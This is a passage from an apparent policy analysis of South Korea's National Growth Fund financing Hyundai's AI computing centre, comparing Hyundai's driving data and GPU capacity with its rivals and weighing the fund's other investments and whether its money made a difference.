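Hyundai's main public evidence for Atria AI is video. In September it showed a test car driving from Pangyo, south of Seoul, to the city centre, and other cars dealing with rain, parked vehicles and unprotected left turns. 최 pointed out that the company had chosen the footage and that reporters didn't ride in the car. The number of times a safety driver has to take over per 1,000 kilometres would be more useful evidence.

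The Gwangju trial could produce that number. *Gwangju to launch real-road autonomous car trial* (Ko, 2026) reports that safety drivers will stay in the cars through the first half of 2027. The Asia Business Daily reported in May that all 200 cars would use Atria AI. Two other developers, Autonomous A2Z and RideFlux, have since joined the trial, so its results may not all reflect Hyundai's model.

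Hyundai is further along in the United States, where its Level 4 robotaxis are launching, though private cars there will not get Level 2++ until 2028, according to The Korea Daily's *Hyundai autonomous driving* (2026). For the truck trials, Hyundai and Kia will supply vehicles to South Korean self-driving software companies. Lee (2026) reported in *Hyundai Motor, Kia to launch Level 4 autonomous truck trials* that the routes are about 100 and 400 kilometres long.

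The group plans to place about 25,000 Atlas robots in its factories in stages, starting with repetitive or dangerous jobs. That is most of a year's output at the planned capacity. 설 wrote that Atlas must still be shown to be safe around people, accurate and worth its cost.

Park said Hyundai could have launched Atria AI sooner but chose 2029 to avoid rushing out an immature system. The Saemangeum data centre won't open until early 2030, after the first Atria cars are due to go into production, so Hyundai will have to train the first version on its existing chips or on new ones at temporary sites. A delay at Saemangeum therefore wouldn't necessarily hold up the 2029 launch. Hyundai can use the data centre for later updates and Level 4.

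### Data and computing compared with rivals

Tesla had gathered an estimated 7 billion miles (11 billion kilometres) of driving data by the end of 2025, Lee reported. By the middle of that year, Waymo had 160 million kilometres and the Chinese company Baidu had 110 million. Hyundai didn't disclose its total. If its 40 recording cars average 30 kilometres an hour, they cover about 5 million kilometres a year and would need 22 years to match Baidu's mid-2025 total.

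Distance driven exaggerates the gap, since much of Tesla's driving is also routine. The Hyundai group has collected 140 petabytes of sensor data from about 12 million connected cars, according to 김, but that is under 12 gigabytes a car, or roughly five hours of compressed video from a single camera. Most of it is probably information such as speed, braking and faults, which won't teach a model much about steering from images.

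A 42dot manager, Jeong Seong-gyun, said Hyundai could overtake its competitors' data within five years of starting mass production. If Hyundai sold 100,000 suitable cars a year and each covered 15,000 kilometres a year, they would cover about 19 billion kilometres in five years. That would pass Tesla's 2025 total, but Tesla's cars will also add to their distance over those years.

Hyundai is closer in computing. 42dot was using more than 2,000 GPUs in May 2026, so 20,000 would be up to ten times as many. Comparing them with Tesla's requires adjusting for chip generation. Tesla told shareholders in July 2025 that its Texas training cluster had reached the equivalent of 67,000 H100s, the Nvidia GPU that preceded Blackwell. XPeng, a Chinese carmaker, said in spring 2025 that it had 10 exaflops of computing, or 10 billion billion operations a second. At about one petaflop per H100, that is roughly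 10,000 H100s.

| Company | GPUs or computing | Rough equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| XPeng, 2025 | 10 exaflops | 10,000 |
| HMG AI Factory, planned | 20,000 GPUs | 46,000 if all are Blackwell |
| Tesla, 2025 | 67,000 H100 equivalents | 67,000 |

The Hyundai figure assumes that a Blackwell chip does about 2.3 times as much training arithmetic as an H100, and would be higher if Hyundai bought newer chips. By this measure, the full purchase would give Hyundai over four times XPeng's 2025 computing and about two-thirds of Tesla's. But Hyundai may not have all its chips until around 2030, and XPeng and Tesla have presumably expanded since 2025. The purchase looks large enough to make Hyundai a serious competitor, but it won't put Hyundai ahead.

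### Owning chips or renting them

Hyundai's firms will rent the GPUs from a company that is 51% owned by the group, so the group will still bear much of the cost if the chips sit idle or become outdated. It could instead rent from an outside provider and return the chips when it no longer needed them.

The choice depends mainly on how busy the chips would be. An owned GPU costs nearly as much when it is idle as when it is working, while a flexible rental costs nothing when nobody is using it. Owning is cheaper when:

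share of hours in use > hourly cost of owning ÷ hourly rental price

The equipment costs about 2,500 won an hour over five years. If electricity, the building, interest and staff add an assumed 1,000 won, the total is 3,500 won. The rental prices below are also assumptions.

| Rental price per GPU-hour (won) | Use at which owning becomes cheaper |
|---|---|
| 4,000 | 88% |
| 5,000 | 70% |
| 7,000 | 50% |

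Hyundai has a decent case that its demand for computing will be steady. The driving model needs constant retraining, and 송 reported that engineers also want the computing for virtual crash tests, aerodynamics and battery cooling. These jobs could fill gaps between large training runs. Demand over the next few years is more doubtful, because Hyundai expects its driving data to grow rapidly only from 2029, when more of its cars will be collecting it, according to WardsAuto (2026). If the group bought most of the 20,000 GPUs before then, many could sit idle while they were newest and most valuable.

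Another reason for Hyundai to own its computers is control over its data. Recordings from customers' cars can reveal where people live and travel, and South Korea restricts how companies handle self-driving research because it counts as a national core technology. Those restrictions once kept Hyundai's researchers from using outside collaboration software. The government has since issued guidelines that allow such software, and in July 2026 Hyundai extended its internal AI service to self-driving research. The rules therefore don't seem to require Hyundai to own its computers, although they may limit which providers it can use.

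Hyundai could also rent computing without sending data abroad. The data centre that Naver is expanding is in Sejong, a city south of Seoul, according to NVIDIA's *At AI Summit, South Korea Outlines Its AI Future*. Hyundai could contract for exclusive use of machines there. Moving 140 petabytes would take about 130 days over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection, but Hyundai could avoid most of that transfer by storing new recordings near the rented chips from the start.

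Because chips become outdated, renting them has an advantage over buying, at least on short contracts. A renter can switch to better chips when they arrive, while an owner has to keep using the old ones or sell them at a loss. A provider will charge for taking that risk, and a customer who signs for five years to get a lower price gives up most of the flexibility.

Owning some GPUs and renting others would probably be cheaper for Hyundai than owning them all. Suppose it needs 8,000 GPUs all year and 20,000 for two months of heavy training. At the costs above, owning all 20,000 would cost 613 billion won a year. Owning 8,000 and renting 12,000 for the two busy months at 5,000 won an hour would cost 333 billion won. However, a large training run needs its chips close together, so Hyundai would have to run some jobs entirely at the rented site, and it might not find 12,000 free GPUs there when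 it wanted them. That is a good reason to own more than 8,000, but Hyundai would need much steadier demand than this to justify owning all 20,000.

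## The other four projects

On the day it backed HMG AI Factory, the committee also approved a total of 2.125 trillion won for Korean Air, Doosan, HD Hydrogen and NX3 Games, slightly less than Hyundai's chip company will receive.

### Korean Air: a research centre and more drones

Korean Air, the country's largest airline, also makes aircraft parts and military drones in Busan. The 1.1 trillion won in loans will pay for a larger drone factory there and a research centre in Bucheon, just west of Seoul. The FSC classes the project as "future air mobility", according to 도. The term usually covers drones and small electric aircraft that could one day carry passengers over cities.

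That label probably made the project eligible. Aerospace doesn't join the fund's list of industries until 2027, and the government added it to support fields such as satellites and launch vehicles, as 박 reported in October. The committee must therefore have approved Korean Air's loans under another heading, most likely future vehicles and mobility. The fund planned to supply 3.1 trillion won for that heading in 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily, and Korean Air would take 35% of it. The April list of megaprojects also named unmanned aircraft, under mobility and defence.

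The security argument for the drone factory is fairly strong. Armies in the Ukraine war have used up drones quickly, and a country that relies on imports may not get enough in a crisis. The research centre is harder to judge because the FSC has not said how much of the money goes to each site. The split also affects the fund's regional target, because Busan is far from the capital while Bucheon is inside the Seoul metropolitan area.

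Korean Air appears to be borrowing the money itself, without a special purpose company. If so, it must repay the loans from its whole business, whether or not the drones sell. The lenders' main risks would then be the usual ones for an airline, such as expensive fuel or a collapse in travel.

### Doosan: the material inside circuit boards

Manufacturers make circuit boards from sheets of copper-clad laminate. A laminate producer soaks glass cloth in resin, lays copper foil on one or both sides, and presses the layers together under heat. The board maker then dissolves the unwanted copper, leaving the wiring, and bonds several sheets into a single board. Chips on the board exchange signals through the copper.

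For slow signals, almost any laminate will do. AI servers are more demanding because their GPUs constantly exchange results, over connections that carry more than 100 billion bits a second. At such speeds the resin and glass around each wire absorb much of the signal's energy and turn it into heat. Engineers estimate this loss, in decibels over 10 centimetres of wire, as:

loss ≈ 9.1 × *f* × √*ε* × tan *δ*

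Here *f* is the signal's frequency in gigahertz, *ε* measures how much the material slows the signal, and tan *δ* measures how readily it absorbs energy. The table applies the formula at 28 gigahertz, a typical frequency for such a connection. The material values are representative, not Doosan's, and the result leaves out losses in the copper.

| Laminate | *ε* | tan *δ* | Loss over 10 cm (decibels) | Signal power that arrives |
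|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.0 | 0.02 | 10.2 | 10% |
| Low-loss | 3.2 | 0.002 | 0.9 | 81% |

A receiver can often decode a weakened signal, but with more errors, and the designer may have to add chips that boost the signal along the way. Makers of AI servers therefore pay more for low-loss laminate, and they need more of it because their boards have many layers.

Doosan will borrow 530 billion won to expand its production lines and build a research centre, and it expects its capacity to rise by about half. Choi describes the product as "high-performance" laminate, which fits the needs of AI servers, and Korean media have reported that Nvidia uses Doosan's laminate in its AI accelerators. Laminate is the base material of the circuit boards that connect processors. The loan counts as strategic because the fund supports the supply chains of its chosen industries as well as the industries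 themselves, according to the Financial Services Commission.

The expansion makes sense if orders keep growing. If Doosan's lines are full today and demand stays flat, the enlarged factory will run at 67% of capacity, and Doosan will have a large new debt but no additional sales. Doosan's other businesses could help it repay, so the loan is less risky than the expansion itself.

This is the fund's second large loan to the Doosan group in three months. Including August's 560 billion won for the chip-testing company Doosan Tesna, the group's approved loans total 1.09 trillion won. The fund caps lending per company, so a group with several eligible companies can borrow more than the cap in total, although Doosan is still well below it.

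### HD Hydrogen: fuel cells

HD Hydrogen belongs to HD Hyundai, a shipbuilding group separate from Hyundai Motor Group. HD Hydrogen's parent, HD Korea Shipbuilding & Offshore Engineering, set it up in August 2024. HD Hydrogen is the fund's first investment in the hydrogen industry, according to Lee.

A fuel cell produces electricity from fuel without burning it. In the solid oxide type that HD Hydrogen makes, air flows past one side of a thin ceramic layer and fuel past the other. At several hundred degrees Celsius, oxygen from the air picks up electrons and passes through the ceramic as charged particles. On the fuel side, it combines with hydrogen to form water and gives up the electrons, which flow back through an outside circuit as electric current. One cell produces less than a volt, so manufacturers combine many cells into a "stack".

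These cells can run on natural gas as well as hydrogen, which makes them easier to sell while hydrogen is scarce and expensive. But they emit carbon dioxide when they run on natural gas, so the project will do less for the climate until customers have a supply of clean hydrogen.

*HD Hydrogen secures W400b in state-backed investment* (Lim, 2026) reports that the 400 billion won will pay for factories that make cells and stacks, and for technical development and day-to-day costs. The target is to produce enough fuel cells each year to generate 100 MW. At 2 kilowatts per GPU, one year's production could power the 50,000 GPUs that Hyundai eventually wants at Saemangeum. According to Lim, the government considers the project strategic because South Korea imports many of the key parts and wants to make them at home.

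HD Hydrogen will issue new redeemable convertible preferred shares directly to the investors, half to the Advanced Strategic Industry Fund and half to private investors. A loan would suit the company badly, because it would have to start paying interest while it was still building factories. Investors can choose between converting the shares and being repaid at maturity. Such shares usually also give them priority over ordinary shareholders when dividends are paid and if the company closes, though lenders still come first.

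Suppose, with invented terms, that the public fund pays 200 billion won for 20 million preferred shares at 10,000 won each. After five years it can convert each of them into one ordinary share or ask for its money back with 3% interest a year, compounded. Repayment would then be:

10,000 × 1.03⁵ = 11,593 won per share

The fund should convert if an ordinary share is worth more than 11,593 won, and ask for repayment if it is worth less. The table excludes dividends, and its share values are assumed to reflect the new shares that conversion creates.

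| Value of an ordinary share after five years (won) | Can the company repay? | Best choice | Public fund receives (billion won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000 | Yes | Convert | 360 |
| 11,000 | Yes | Repayment | 232 |
| 5,000 | Yes | Repayment | 232 |
| 5,000 | No | Convert, or wait | About 100 if it converts and sells |

The fund earns the same return as on a 3% loan if it takes repayment, and far more if the company does very well. This is a better deal for a public investor than ordinary shares on the same terms, because the fund shares in the company's success and has some protection if the results are disappointing.

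The last row shows the main weakness. Korean law lets a company redeem such shares only out of profits it could otherwise distribute to shareholders. A young manufacturer that has lost money for years while building factories may have no such profits, even if it has cash. The right to repayment therefore protects the fund well if the company's growth is mediocre, but poorly if the company fails. A promise by the parent company to buy the shares would greatly reduce that risk, but neither Lim nor Lee mentions one. Their reports also omit the conversion price, dividend and maturity date, so the real deal could be noticeably better or worse than this example.

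### NX3 Games: following the state's venture money

NX3 Games develops *Lord Nine*, an online role-playing game that the Korean company Smilegate publishes and that turned two in July 2026, according to iNews24. The committee approved 95 billion won for NX3 through a project fund, which raises money for a single investment that its backers know in advance. The FSC hasn't named a game that the money will pay for, or said whether it will pay for something else, such as the studio's growth.

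Games became eligible after the cabinet amended the decree that lists the eligible industries. The amendment, made on 18 November 2025, three weeks before the fund opened, added cultural content and suppliers of key minerals to the original ten fields, according to The Asia Business Daily's *150 Trillion Won National Growth Fund to Support Cultural Content Industry*. The FSC gave films, performances and K-pop venues as examples of cultural content. It didn't mention games, but South Korean law treats them as part of the cultural industries.

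The government then planned to put 1 trillion won into media and content through the fund in 2026, according to Inven Global's *Korea to Formally Request Expanded China Game License (ISBN) Approvals*. NX3's investment is just under a tenth of that. The fund had already backed Korean cultural content in its August round, as 김 (2026) reported in *국민성장펀드, 로봇·K콘텐츠 집중 지원...누적 17.9조 원 승인*. It has also contributed to the 150 billion won K-Culture Value-Up Fund, most of which is for companies working on AI and intellectual property, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Establish 150 Billion Won K-Culture Fund... Expanding Large-Scale Content Investment*.

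NX3's earlier backer, the Korea Fund of Funds, is a state fund that invests in venture funds, whose private managers then choose young companies. The Asia Business Daily's *Government Launches 120 Billion Won Fund for K-Games Growth* describes one of these venture funds, which has no known link to NX3. The culture ministry supplied 60 billion won, the games company Nexon 58.8 billion and the fund's manager 1.2 billion. A fund of that size can support many small studios but can't give any of them 95 billion won.

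In June 2026 the FSC and the ministry for small businesses introduced a "relay" to fill this gap, according to *모태펀드-국민성장펀드 '투자 이어달리기' 가동…K-빅테크에 대규모 자금 붓는다* (류, 2026). Venture managers pick promising companies they have helped grow with fund-of-funds money, and the National Growth Fund then invests much larger sums in them. 도 reported that NX3 is the first case.

The relay lets the National Growth Fund draw on a specialist's judgement, since a venture manager has already studied the company and risked money on it. But the manager also gains when a bigger investor arrives. If an early fund bought its shares at 1,000 won each and the new investor pays 3,000, the early stake triples on paper before the studio has sold anything more. Because the state has money in both funds, one public programme can make another look successful, so the committee needs to judge the price for itself.

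Shares suit a game developer better than a loan because it spends most of its money on wages, often for years before a release, and owns little that a lender could seize if players lose interest. The strategic case is weaker than for the other three companies. Games earn South Korea a lot of export income, but no other industry would have to stop work if NX3 failed, whereas a server maker might have to stop if it couldn't get laminate.

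### Who gets loans, and who needs the AI boom

Korean Air and Doosan got loans because they have income from existing businesses and can make regular payments. HD Hydrogen and NX3 mainly offer investors the hope of growth, so the fund is taking shares in them, directly in one case and through a manager in the other. Matching the finance to the company this way is sensible, but loans make up 77% of the money for these four companies and 78% of the November round, including Hyundai's. That doesn't fit the FSC's original promise that the fund would invest more than it lent.

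Of the four, Doosan depends most on AI demand, because the fastest-growing use for its best laminate is in AI servers. HD Hydrogen depends on it less directly. Data centres that can't get a large enough grid connection are a growing market for fuel cells, and the American manufacturer Bloom Energy already sells them solid oxide systems. But HD Hydrogen could also sell to factories and power companies, and neither Lim nor Lee mentions data centres among its plans. Demand for Korean Air's drones comes mostly from defence budgets, while NX3 depends on attracting players.

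Hyundai and Doosan together account for 63% of the November total. If companies cut AI spending, Doosan would lose laminate orders and HMG AI Factory's chips would lose resale value. Doosan would probably be hurt sooner, because its customers can stop ordering within months, while Hyundai's firms would still need computing to develop their own cars and robots.

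## What the fund financed in its first year

After the November vote, the National Growth Fund had approved 28.3 trillion won, or 94.3% of the year's target. By the end of the month the total was 32.37 trillion, according to 전 (2026), in *국민성장펀드 7.2조 블라인드 자금 결성…중소·중견기업 투자 탄력*. According to 도, the smaller figure included the budget money in the policy funds and the individual investors' funds. The larger figure covers everything that managers had raised for their funds by the end of the month. Most of the increase is probably money that managers have raised but not yet invested, since the committee is unlikely to have approved another 4 trillion won of projects in four days.

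### What counts as an approval

| Channel | 2026 plan (trillion won) | Total at end of November (trillion won) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct equity | 3 | 3.69 | 11% |
| Indirect equity | 7 | 9.76 | 30% |
| Infrastructure | 10 | 8.31 | 26% |
| Low-interest loans | 10 | 10.61 | 33% |
| Total | 30 | 32.37 | 100% |

The fund passed its target because private managers raised more than planned. If they had raised only 7 trillion won, the total would have been 29.6 trillion.

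The 32.37 trillion won total also includes a lot of private money. At the end of April, the public Advanced Strategic Industry Fund accounted for about 3.9 trillion of the 8.4 trillion won approved, or 46%. (Digital Today printed both numbers ten times too large.) If that share held for the rest of the year, the fund's part of the total would be about 15 trillion won.

For some rounds, it is unclear what the FSC counted. In May it announced 4.14 trillion won for five projects, and the running total rose by that amount. But the sums listed for those projects in The Asia Business Daily's *National Growth Fund to Directly Invest 800 Billion Won in FuriosaAI* total only 1.84 trillion. The remaining 2.3 trillion may be the rest of the financing for two data centres that the games group Smilegate is building, since the other four projects are ordinary loans or share purchases.

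By the end of July, the fund had paid out about a quarter of the money it had approved. Payments totaled 4.1 trillion won, according to 뉴스토마토's *(정책금융 1년 성적표)②공급 150조 달성했다는데…'순증' 없는 껍데기 생산적 금융* (2026). Approvals stood at 17.9 trillion won a month later, including 1.19 trillion from the August round.

A gap of that size is normal when borrowers draw their loans as they build. But to reach KDB's estimate of 13.5 trillion won for 2027, the pace has to rise to 1.1 trillion won a month, about twice the average for the first seven months of 2026, if both figures count the same money. A finance-industry official told 류 that how quickly approvals turn into company investment matters more than their size, which seems right.

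### The main AI deals

On 30 April the committee approved 560 billion won of equity for Upstage, which develops large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Upstage sells mainly to companies and government agencies. It makes software that turns their documents into data that AI can learn from, and builds models that work with their internal data. The Asia Business Daily reported that the public fund supplied 100 billion won, KDB 30 billion, and Mirae Asset and other private investors 430 billion.

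The committee approved equity for the national AI computing centre in Haenam on the same day. Its chips will include GPUs and neural processing units (NPUs), which are designed only for the arithmetic in AI models.

FuriosaAI, a South Korean company that designs NPUs, followed on 28 May with 800 billion won of equity, 370 billion of it from the public fund. The money is for designing and mass-producing a chip that uses HBM4, a type of memory that stacks chips in layers to feed data to the processor faster. An FSC official said the investment should give FuriosaAI enough capital to get through full-scale mass production. 유 (2026) reported in *국민성장펀드가 찍은 AI 3총사···'서비스' 아닌 '인프라'에 베팅* that by early June the fund had also decided to invest in Rebellions, another South Korean AI chip designer. 유 noted that Upstage, Rebellions and FuriosaAI all make models or chips that other businesses build on,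 and that none is mainly a chatbot or AI-agent company.

| Recipient | Form of finance | Amount (billion won) | From the Advanced Strategic Industry Fund (billion won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstage | Equity | 560 | 100 |
| National AI computing centre | Equity, with up to 2 trillion won of loans planned | 400 | 18 |
| FuriosaAI | Equity | 800 | 370 |
| Smilegate data centres | Equity and subordinated loans, half each | 500 | No split given |
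| HMG AI Factory | Equity and low-interest loans | 2,204.1 | 1,216 |

Hyundai's package is almost as large as the other four combined. The public fund is putting more of its own money into HMG AI Factory than into those four, even if it supplies all of Smilegate's 500 billion won.

The loans in the Smilegate deal are subordinated, so the fund is evidently willing to be repaid after other lenders in a data-centre project. Whether it has agreed to this for Hyundai is not public.

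### Domestic models, domestic chips and imported GPUs

The fund backs Upstage so that South Korean companies and ministries have a domestic alternative to foreign AI models. The investments in FuriosaAI and Rebellions are part of what 유 calls a "K-Nvidia" strategy to make the country less dependent on Nvidia's chips. Hyundai's firms want a large amount of computing for cars and robots as soon as possible, and will most likely get it from Nvidia.

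For now, the last two aims conflict only slightly. FuriosaAI designs its chips for inference, which means running finished models, and tries to make them use less electricity than GPUs, according to Financial News (2026). Hyundai needs its GPUs mostly for training and simulation. Simulating a street also involves drawing it from the car's point of view, which GPUs do well and NPUs generally can't. Tae Yoon-seon, an analyst at KB Securities, told the newspaper that the centre of the market was moving from training to inference. If so, FuriosaAI could grow quickly without winning any of Hyundai's training work.

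The conflict will probably worsen over time, because engineers write software for the chips they have. If Hyundai's developers spend five years building driving models with Nvidia's tools, switching to another company's chips will mean rewriting and retesting much of that work. FuriosaAI and Rebellions need big customers as well as capital, and a public fund that owns 49% of a chip-buying company could have helped them find one. HMG AI Factory might, for example, have bought a few hundred NPUs to sort through recorded driving video, but the November announcement mentions only GPUs.

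The fund has now invested in both South Korean NPUs and the GPUs they compete with. If the NPUs become good enough to replace GPUs, the fund's shares in FuriosaAI should rise in value while HMG AI Factory's equipment loses resale value. This is a reasonable hedge for an investor but less coherent as industrial policy, since the public fund is putting more than three times as much into Hyundai's GPUs as into FuriosaAI.

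The Haenam centre is better in this respect because domestic chips can be tested there alongside GPUs. It could also be more useful than HMG AI Factory to Upstage, which needs computing of its own, because HMG AI Factory's planned tenants are all Hyundai group firms.

### Three overlapping AI totals

The government has published three figures for the fund's support of AI, and it would be a mistake to add them together. On 1 December, the FSC said the fund had provided more than 8 trillion won to AI-related firms through November and would invest more than 10 trillion won in 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *Public Growth Fund to invest over W10tr in key AI-related sectors* (2026). In July, the FSC and the industry ministry announced about 16 trillion won for physical AI.

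"Provided" in the first figure almost certainly means "approved". The whole fund had paid out only 4.1 trillion won by the end of July, and the 8 trillion presumably includes the Hyundai money, which has not yet been spent. The five deals in the table above total 4.46 trillion. The rest of the 8 trillion may include Rebellions, loans to chipmakers or the larger sum that the FSC seems to have counted for Smilegate, but the commission has not said what it counts as "AI-related".

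The AI budget would grow from 8 trillion won to 10 trillion won in 2027 because the whole fund is growing. AI's share would stay at about 25%, measured against the 32.37 trillion won approved by the end of November and the 40 trillion won target for 2027.

According to 이 (2026), in *AI로 제조업 대전환… 로봇·반도체 등 6개분야에 16兆 푼다 [피지컬AI 투자 속도]*, the 16 trillion won for physical AI was to come out of the 30 trillion won planned for 2026, so it is not additional money either. The plan covers AI, robots, future cars, defence, semiconductors and batteries, so a battery factory can count towards it even if it is not an AI project in the usual sense. The first investment under the plan was an 80 billion won loan to LS Cable & System for a factory that makes undersea power cables. The loan qualified because the company is introducing AI into production and quality checks.

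The timing suggests that the government also counted earlier approvals toward the 16 trillion won plan. The fund had approved 13.6 trillion won for 19 projects by late June, according to The Asia Business Daily's *National Growth Fund Invests 370 Billion Won in Wind Power*, which left 16.4 trillion won of the year's target. If the 16 trillion won had all been new approvals, the fund would have had almost nothing left in the second half of the year for other sectors such as biotechnology and energy. Hyundai's package fits both the 16 trillion won plan and the FSC's 8 trillion won total, and FuriosaAI's may too.

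### Loans and equity

The November round consisted mostly of loans, but by the end of that month the fund's two equity channels had reached a total of 13.45 trillion won, compared with 10.61 trillion won of low-interest loans. The infrastructure channel mixes equity and loans. If a third of that channel's money is equity, equity makes up half of everything the fund approved, and the FSC has kept its promise to invest more than it lends.

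That result depends on money that funds have not yet invested. Without the blind funds and the individual investors' funds, about 24 trillion won remains for specific projects. Low-interest loans make up 45% of that, infrastructure 35% and equity about 20%. Companies that applied to the fund directly were therefore much more likely to get a loan than an equity investment.

Hyundai received both direct equity and low-interest loans. If the channel totals include private money, as the November announcement did, its 440.8 billion won of equity is 12% of all direct equity approved by the end of November, and its loans are 17% of all low-interest loans. The whole package is just under 7% of the 32.37 trillion won.

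### Large companies, small companies and regions

뉴스토마토 found that KDB and IBK disclosed how much they had supplied for the government's finance programme but little about how they had divided it. Such disclosure is possible, since KAMCO, the state asset manager, gave figures by region, company size and type of support. For the National Growth Fund, outsiders have to work out the breakdown from individual announcements.

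The table below covers 23 projects worth 8.75 trillion won, from the rounds of late April, May, August and November, plus LS Cable's loan in June. These projects make up 27% of the fund's total, so a few very large loans in other rounds could change the proportions. The August amounts exclude private money.

| Type of recipient | Projects | Amount (billion won) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates of the largest business groups, such as Hyundai, LG and SK | 10 | 5,774.1 | 66.0% |
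| Young technology companies | 3 | 1,455.0 | 16.6% |
| Other established companies | 9 | 1,121.5 | 12.8% |
| National AI computing centre | 1 | 400.0 | 4.6% |

Hyundai accounts for a quarter of the money in the table. Without it, the largest groups' share would still be 55%. The smallest loans went to companies such as Foosung and Samdong. Foosung, a chip-materials maker in Ulsan, received 16.5 billion won through a simplified procedure for smaller regional firms. Samdong, which makes parts for electric motors, received 10 billion won. Hyundai's package is more than 130 times the size of Foosung's loan.

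Smaller companies will get more through the blind funds. All 17 funds that closed by the end of November mainly target small and mid-sized companies, according to 전, and two are reserved for companies outside the Seoul area. Managers must invest at least 60% of each fund's target size in the companies it was set up to support. The targets totalled 3.8 trillion won, so the guaranteed minimum is about 2.3 trillion. The managers raised 7.18 trillion and may well invest more than the minimum in smaller companies.

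Lawmakers at parliament's October audit also accused the fund of favouring the capital region and large companies, according to 김 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 200조로 덩치 키우는 국민성장펀드…심의·쏠림·손실보전 '논란'*.

Of the 8.75 trillion won in the table, at least 3.57 trillion, or 41%, is for sites outside the Seoul area. Besides Saemangeum and Haenam, these include an LG battery factory in Cheongju and a cathode-material plant in Daegu. Doosan Tesna's 560 billion won is for two factories inside the Seoul area. Korean Air's loan is for sites both inside and outside it, and the announcements for most of the other projects don't give a location, so the true share is probably above 41%.

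Hyundai's package accounts for 62% of the money that is clearly for other regions. Without it, their share would fall from 41% to 21%. The FSC therefore needs large projects like this one to reach its 40% regional target, even though they increase the fund's tilt towards large companies. A data centre also creates fewer permanent jobs than most factories that cost the same. The fund is putting 150 billion won into Wonik Robotics for a robot-hand factory and an AI centre in Wanju, in the same province as Saemangeum. That investment may create more local jobs per won than Hyundai's GPUs.

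## Whether public money should finance large companies' AI hardware

The government created the National Growth Fund because it thinks private investors put too little money into new industries. That argument is harder to apply to Hyundai's GPUs, because the buyer is one of the country's richest business groups and had announced the project nine months before the fund approved any money.

Most of the public argument is broader than this deal. Parliament audited the fund in October, before the committee voted on HMG AI Factory. Critics of the government's regional megaprojects have written mainly about chip factories and data centres many times larger than Hyundai's, but some of their objections also apply to Hyundai.

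### The government's case

When the Financial Services Commission announced the fund in September 2025, it argued that other countries were using large investments and high tariffs to get ahead in advanced industries. It also expected near-zero growth in South Korea that year and cited the country's low birth rate and ageing population. It compared the fund with earlier turning points, such as the Gyeongbu Expressway and the move into heavy industry, and forecast that it would generate up to 125 trillion won in added value.

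The commission also blamed the banks, which prefer to lend against collateral and rely on the gap between loan and deposit rates for income. In July the commission's chairman, Lee Eog-weon, said the fund would stimulate private investment in physical AI (이, 2026, *AI로 제조업 대전환… 로봇·반도체 등 6개분야에 16兆 푼다*).

Ministers also make a regional argument for Saemangeum. Park Hong-keun, the planning and budget minister, visited Hyundai's site on 28 October and promised to make it a leading example of balanced national development, as 함 (2026) reported in *현대차그룹 새만금 8.9조 투자에 정부 힘 싣는다... 교통망 확충·보조금 지원 추진*. Finally, the government argues that the public will share the profits.

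The argument that foreign rivals receive state support is sound for chip factories, which the United States and other countries subsidise heavily. It is weaker for a company that buys chips. Tesla, for example, paid for its own training computers. Chinese carmakers are a better comparison because local governments and state banks have often helped to finance them, but a slightly cheaper loan for GPUs would do little to offset that support.

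The argument that banks are too cautious to lend fits this case even less well. Patient capital makes sense for a drug that needs ten years of trials, but a GPU is outdated after five years, and Hyundai Motor and Kia will pay the rent on these. A bank that refuses to lend to a start-up with no revenue may be willing to lend on those terms.

### Whether Hyundai would have bought the chips anyway

Economists call the effect of public money on what a company does "additionality". If Hyundai would have bought the same 20,000 GPUs at the same time and put them in the same place without the fund, the fund's additionality is zero and public money has only made the purchase cheaper. But the fund could have made the purchase larger, brought it forward or moved it to Saemangeum.

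Hyundai could clearly afford the chips. The table compares the fund's 1.216 trillion won with some of the group's own figures. The profit and investment figures come from 송 (2026), *현대차, 3분기 영업익 5.5% 증가…연간 판매·영업이익률 목표 하향*, and the tariff and buyback figures come from 송's second report on the same results call. 김 (2026) reported the plan for the south-east in *새만금 9조·영남권 42조…현대차, 서남-동남권 잇는 '첨단산업 지도' 그린다*.

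| Item | Amount (trillion won) | Multiple of the fund's 1.216 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Motor's operating profit, third quarter of 2026 | 2.68 | 2.2 |
| Its 2026 investment plan for the car division | 16.0 | 13 |
| Cut to that plan in October | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Expected cost of US tariffs in 2026 | About 4 | 3.3 |
| Share buyback planned in 2024, now under review | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| The group's investment plan for the south-east | 42 | 35 |

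These figures leave out Kia, whose sales and operating profit both grew by more than 10% in the quarter, according to *현대차 '수익성 방어'·기아 '외형 성장'···엇갈린 3분기 성적표(종합)* (권, 2026). Operating profit isn't the same as spare cash, but the amounts differ so much that the distinction hardly matters. If Hyundai Motor had bought all the equipment alone over five years, it would have spent about 441 billion won a year, or 2.8% of the car division's investment plan.

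Borrowing wouldn't have been a problem either. By 2024 all three big international rating agencies had raised Hyundai Motor to the single-A range, which lets a company borrow at rates not far above its government's. If the fund's loan is one percentage point cheaper than Hyundai Motor's own borrowing, it would save about 30 billion won over five years, or roughly 1% of one quarter's operating profit. A saving of that size is unlikely to have decided whether the group would buy its AI computers.

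The order of events also suggests, though only weakly, that Hyundai wanted the chips regardless of the fund. It announced its plan for 50,000 GPUs with Nvidia in October 2025, before the fund opened, and committed itself to Saemangeum in February 2026. But the government had already announced the fund in September 2025 and was discussing Saemangeum with Hyundai by February. When AutoEver disclosed its 26% stake on 30 October 2026, four weeks before the vote, that percentage already accounted for the fund's share of the equity. Hyundai seems to have expected public money from early on, but that doesn't show that it needed the money.

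The best evidence for the government's case is that Hyundai is under some pressure. Hyundai Motor sold 11.3% fewer vehicles in the third quarter than a year earlier and lowered its target for the year's profit margin. It cut 1.8 trillion won from the investment plan after reviewing the priority and timing of its projects. A data centre that won't open until 2030 is the kind of project a finance department postpones in such a year. Chang Jae-hoon, a vice-chairman of the group, told visiting politicians in October that speed was the most important thing at Saemangeum, according to iNews24. If the fund made a difference, it most likely affected the project's timing.

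As a rough guess, there is a 50% chance that Hyundai would have bought all 20,000 GPUs by 2031 without the fund, a 35% chance that it would have bought around 14,000 and a 15% chance that it would have bought only 5,000. These odds give an average of about 15,700, so the fund would be responsible for about 4,300 extra GPUs, or 22% of the purchase.

The deal isn't necessarily bad if it leads to few extra GPUs, because a loan costs the public much less than its face value. The table shows how much interest the fund gives up over five years for each extra GPU. The one-point discount assumes that Hyundai has guaranteed the loan, and the four-point discount assumes that it hasn't.

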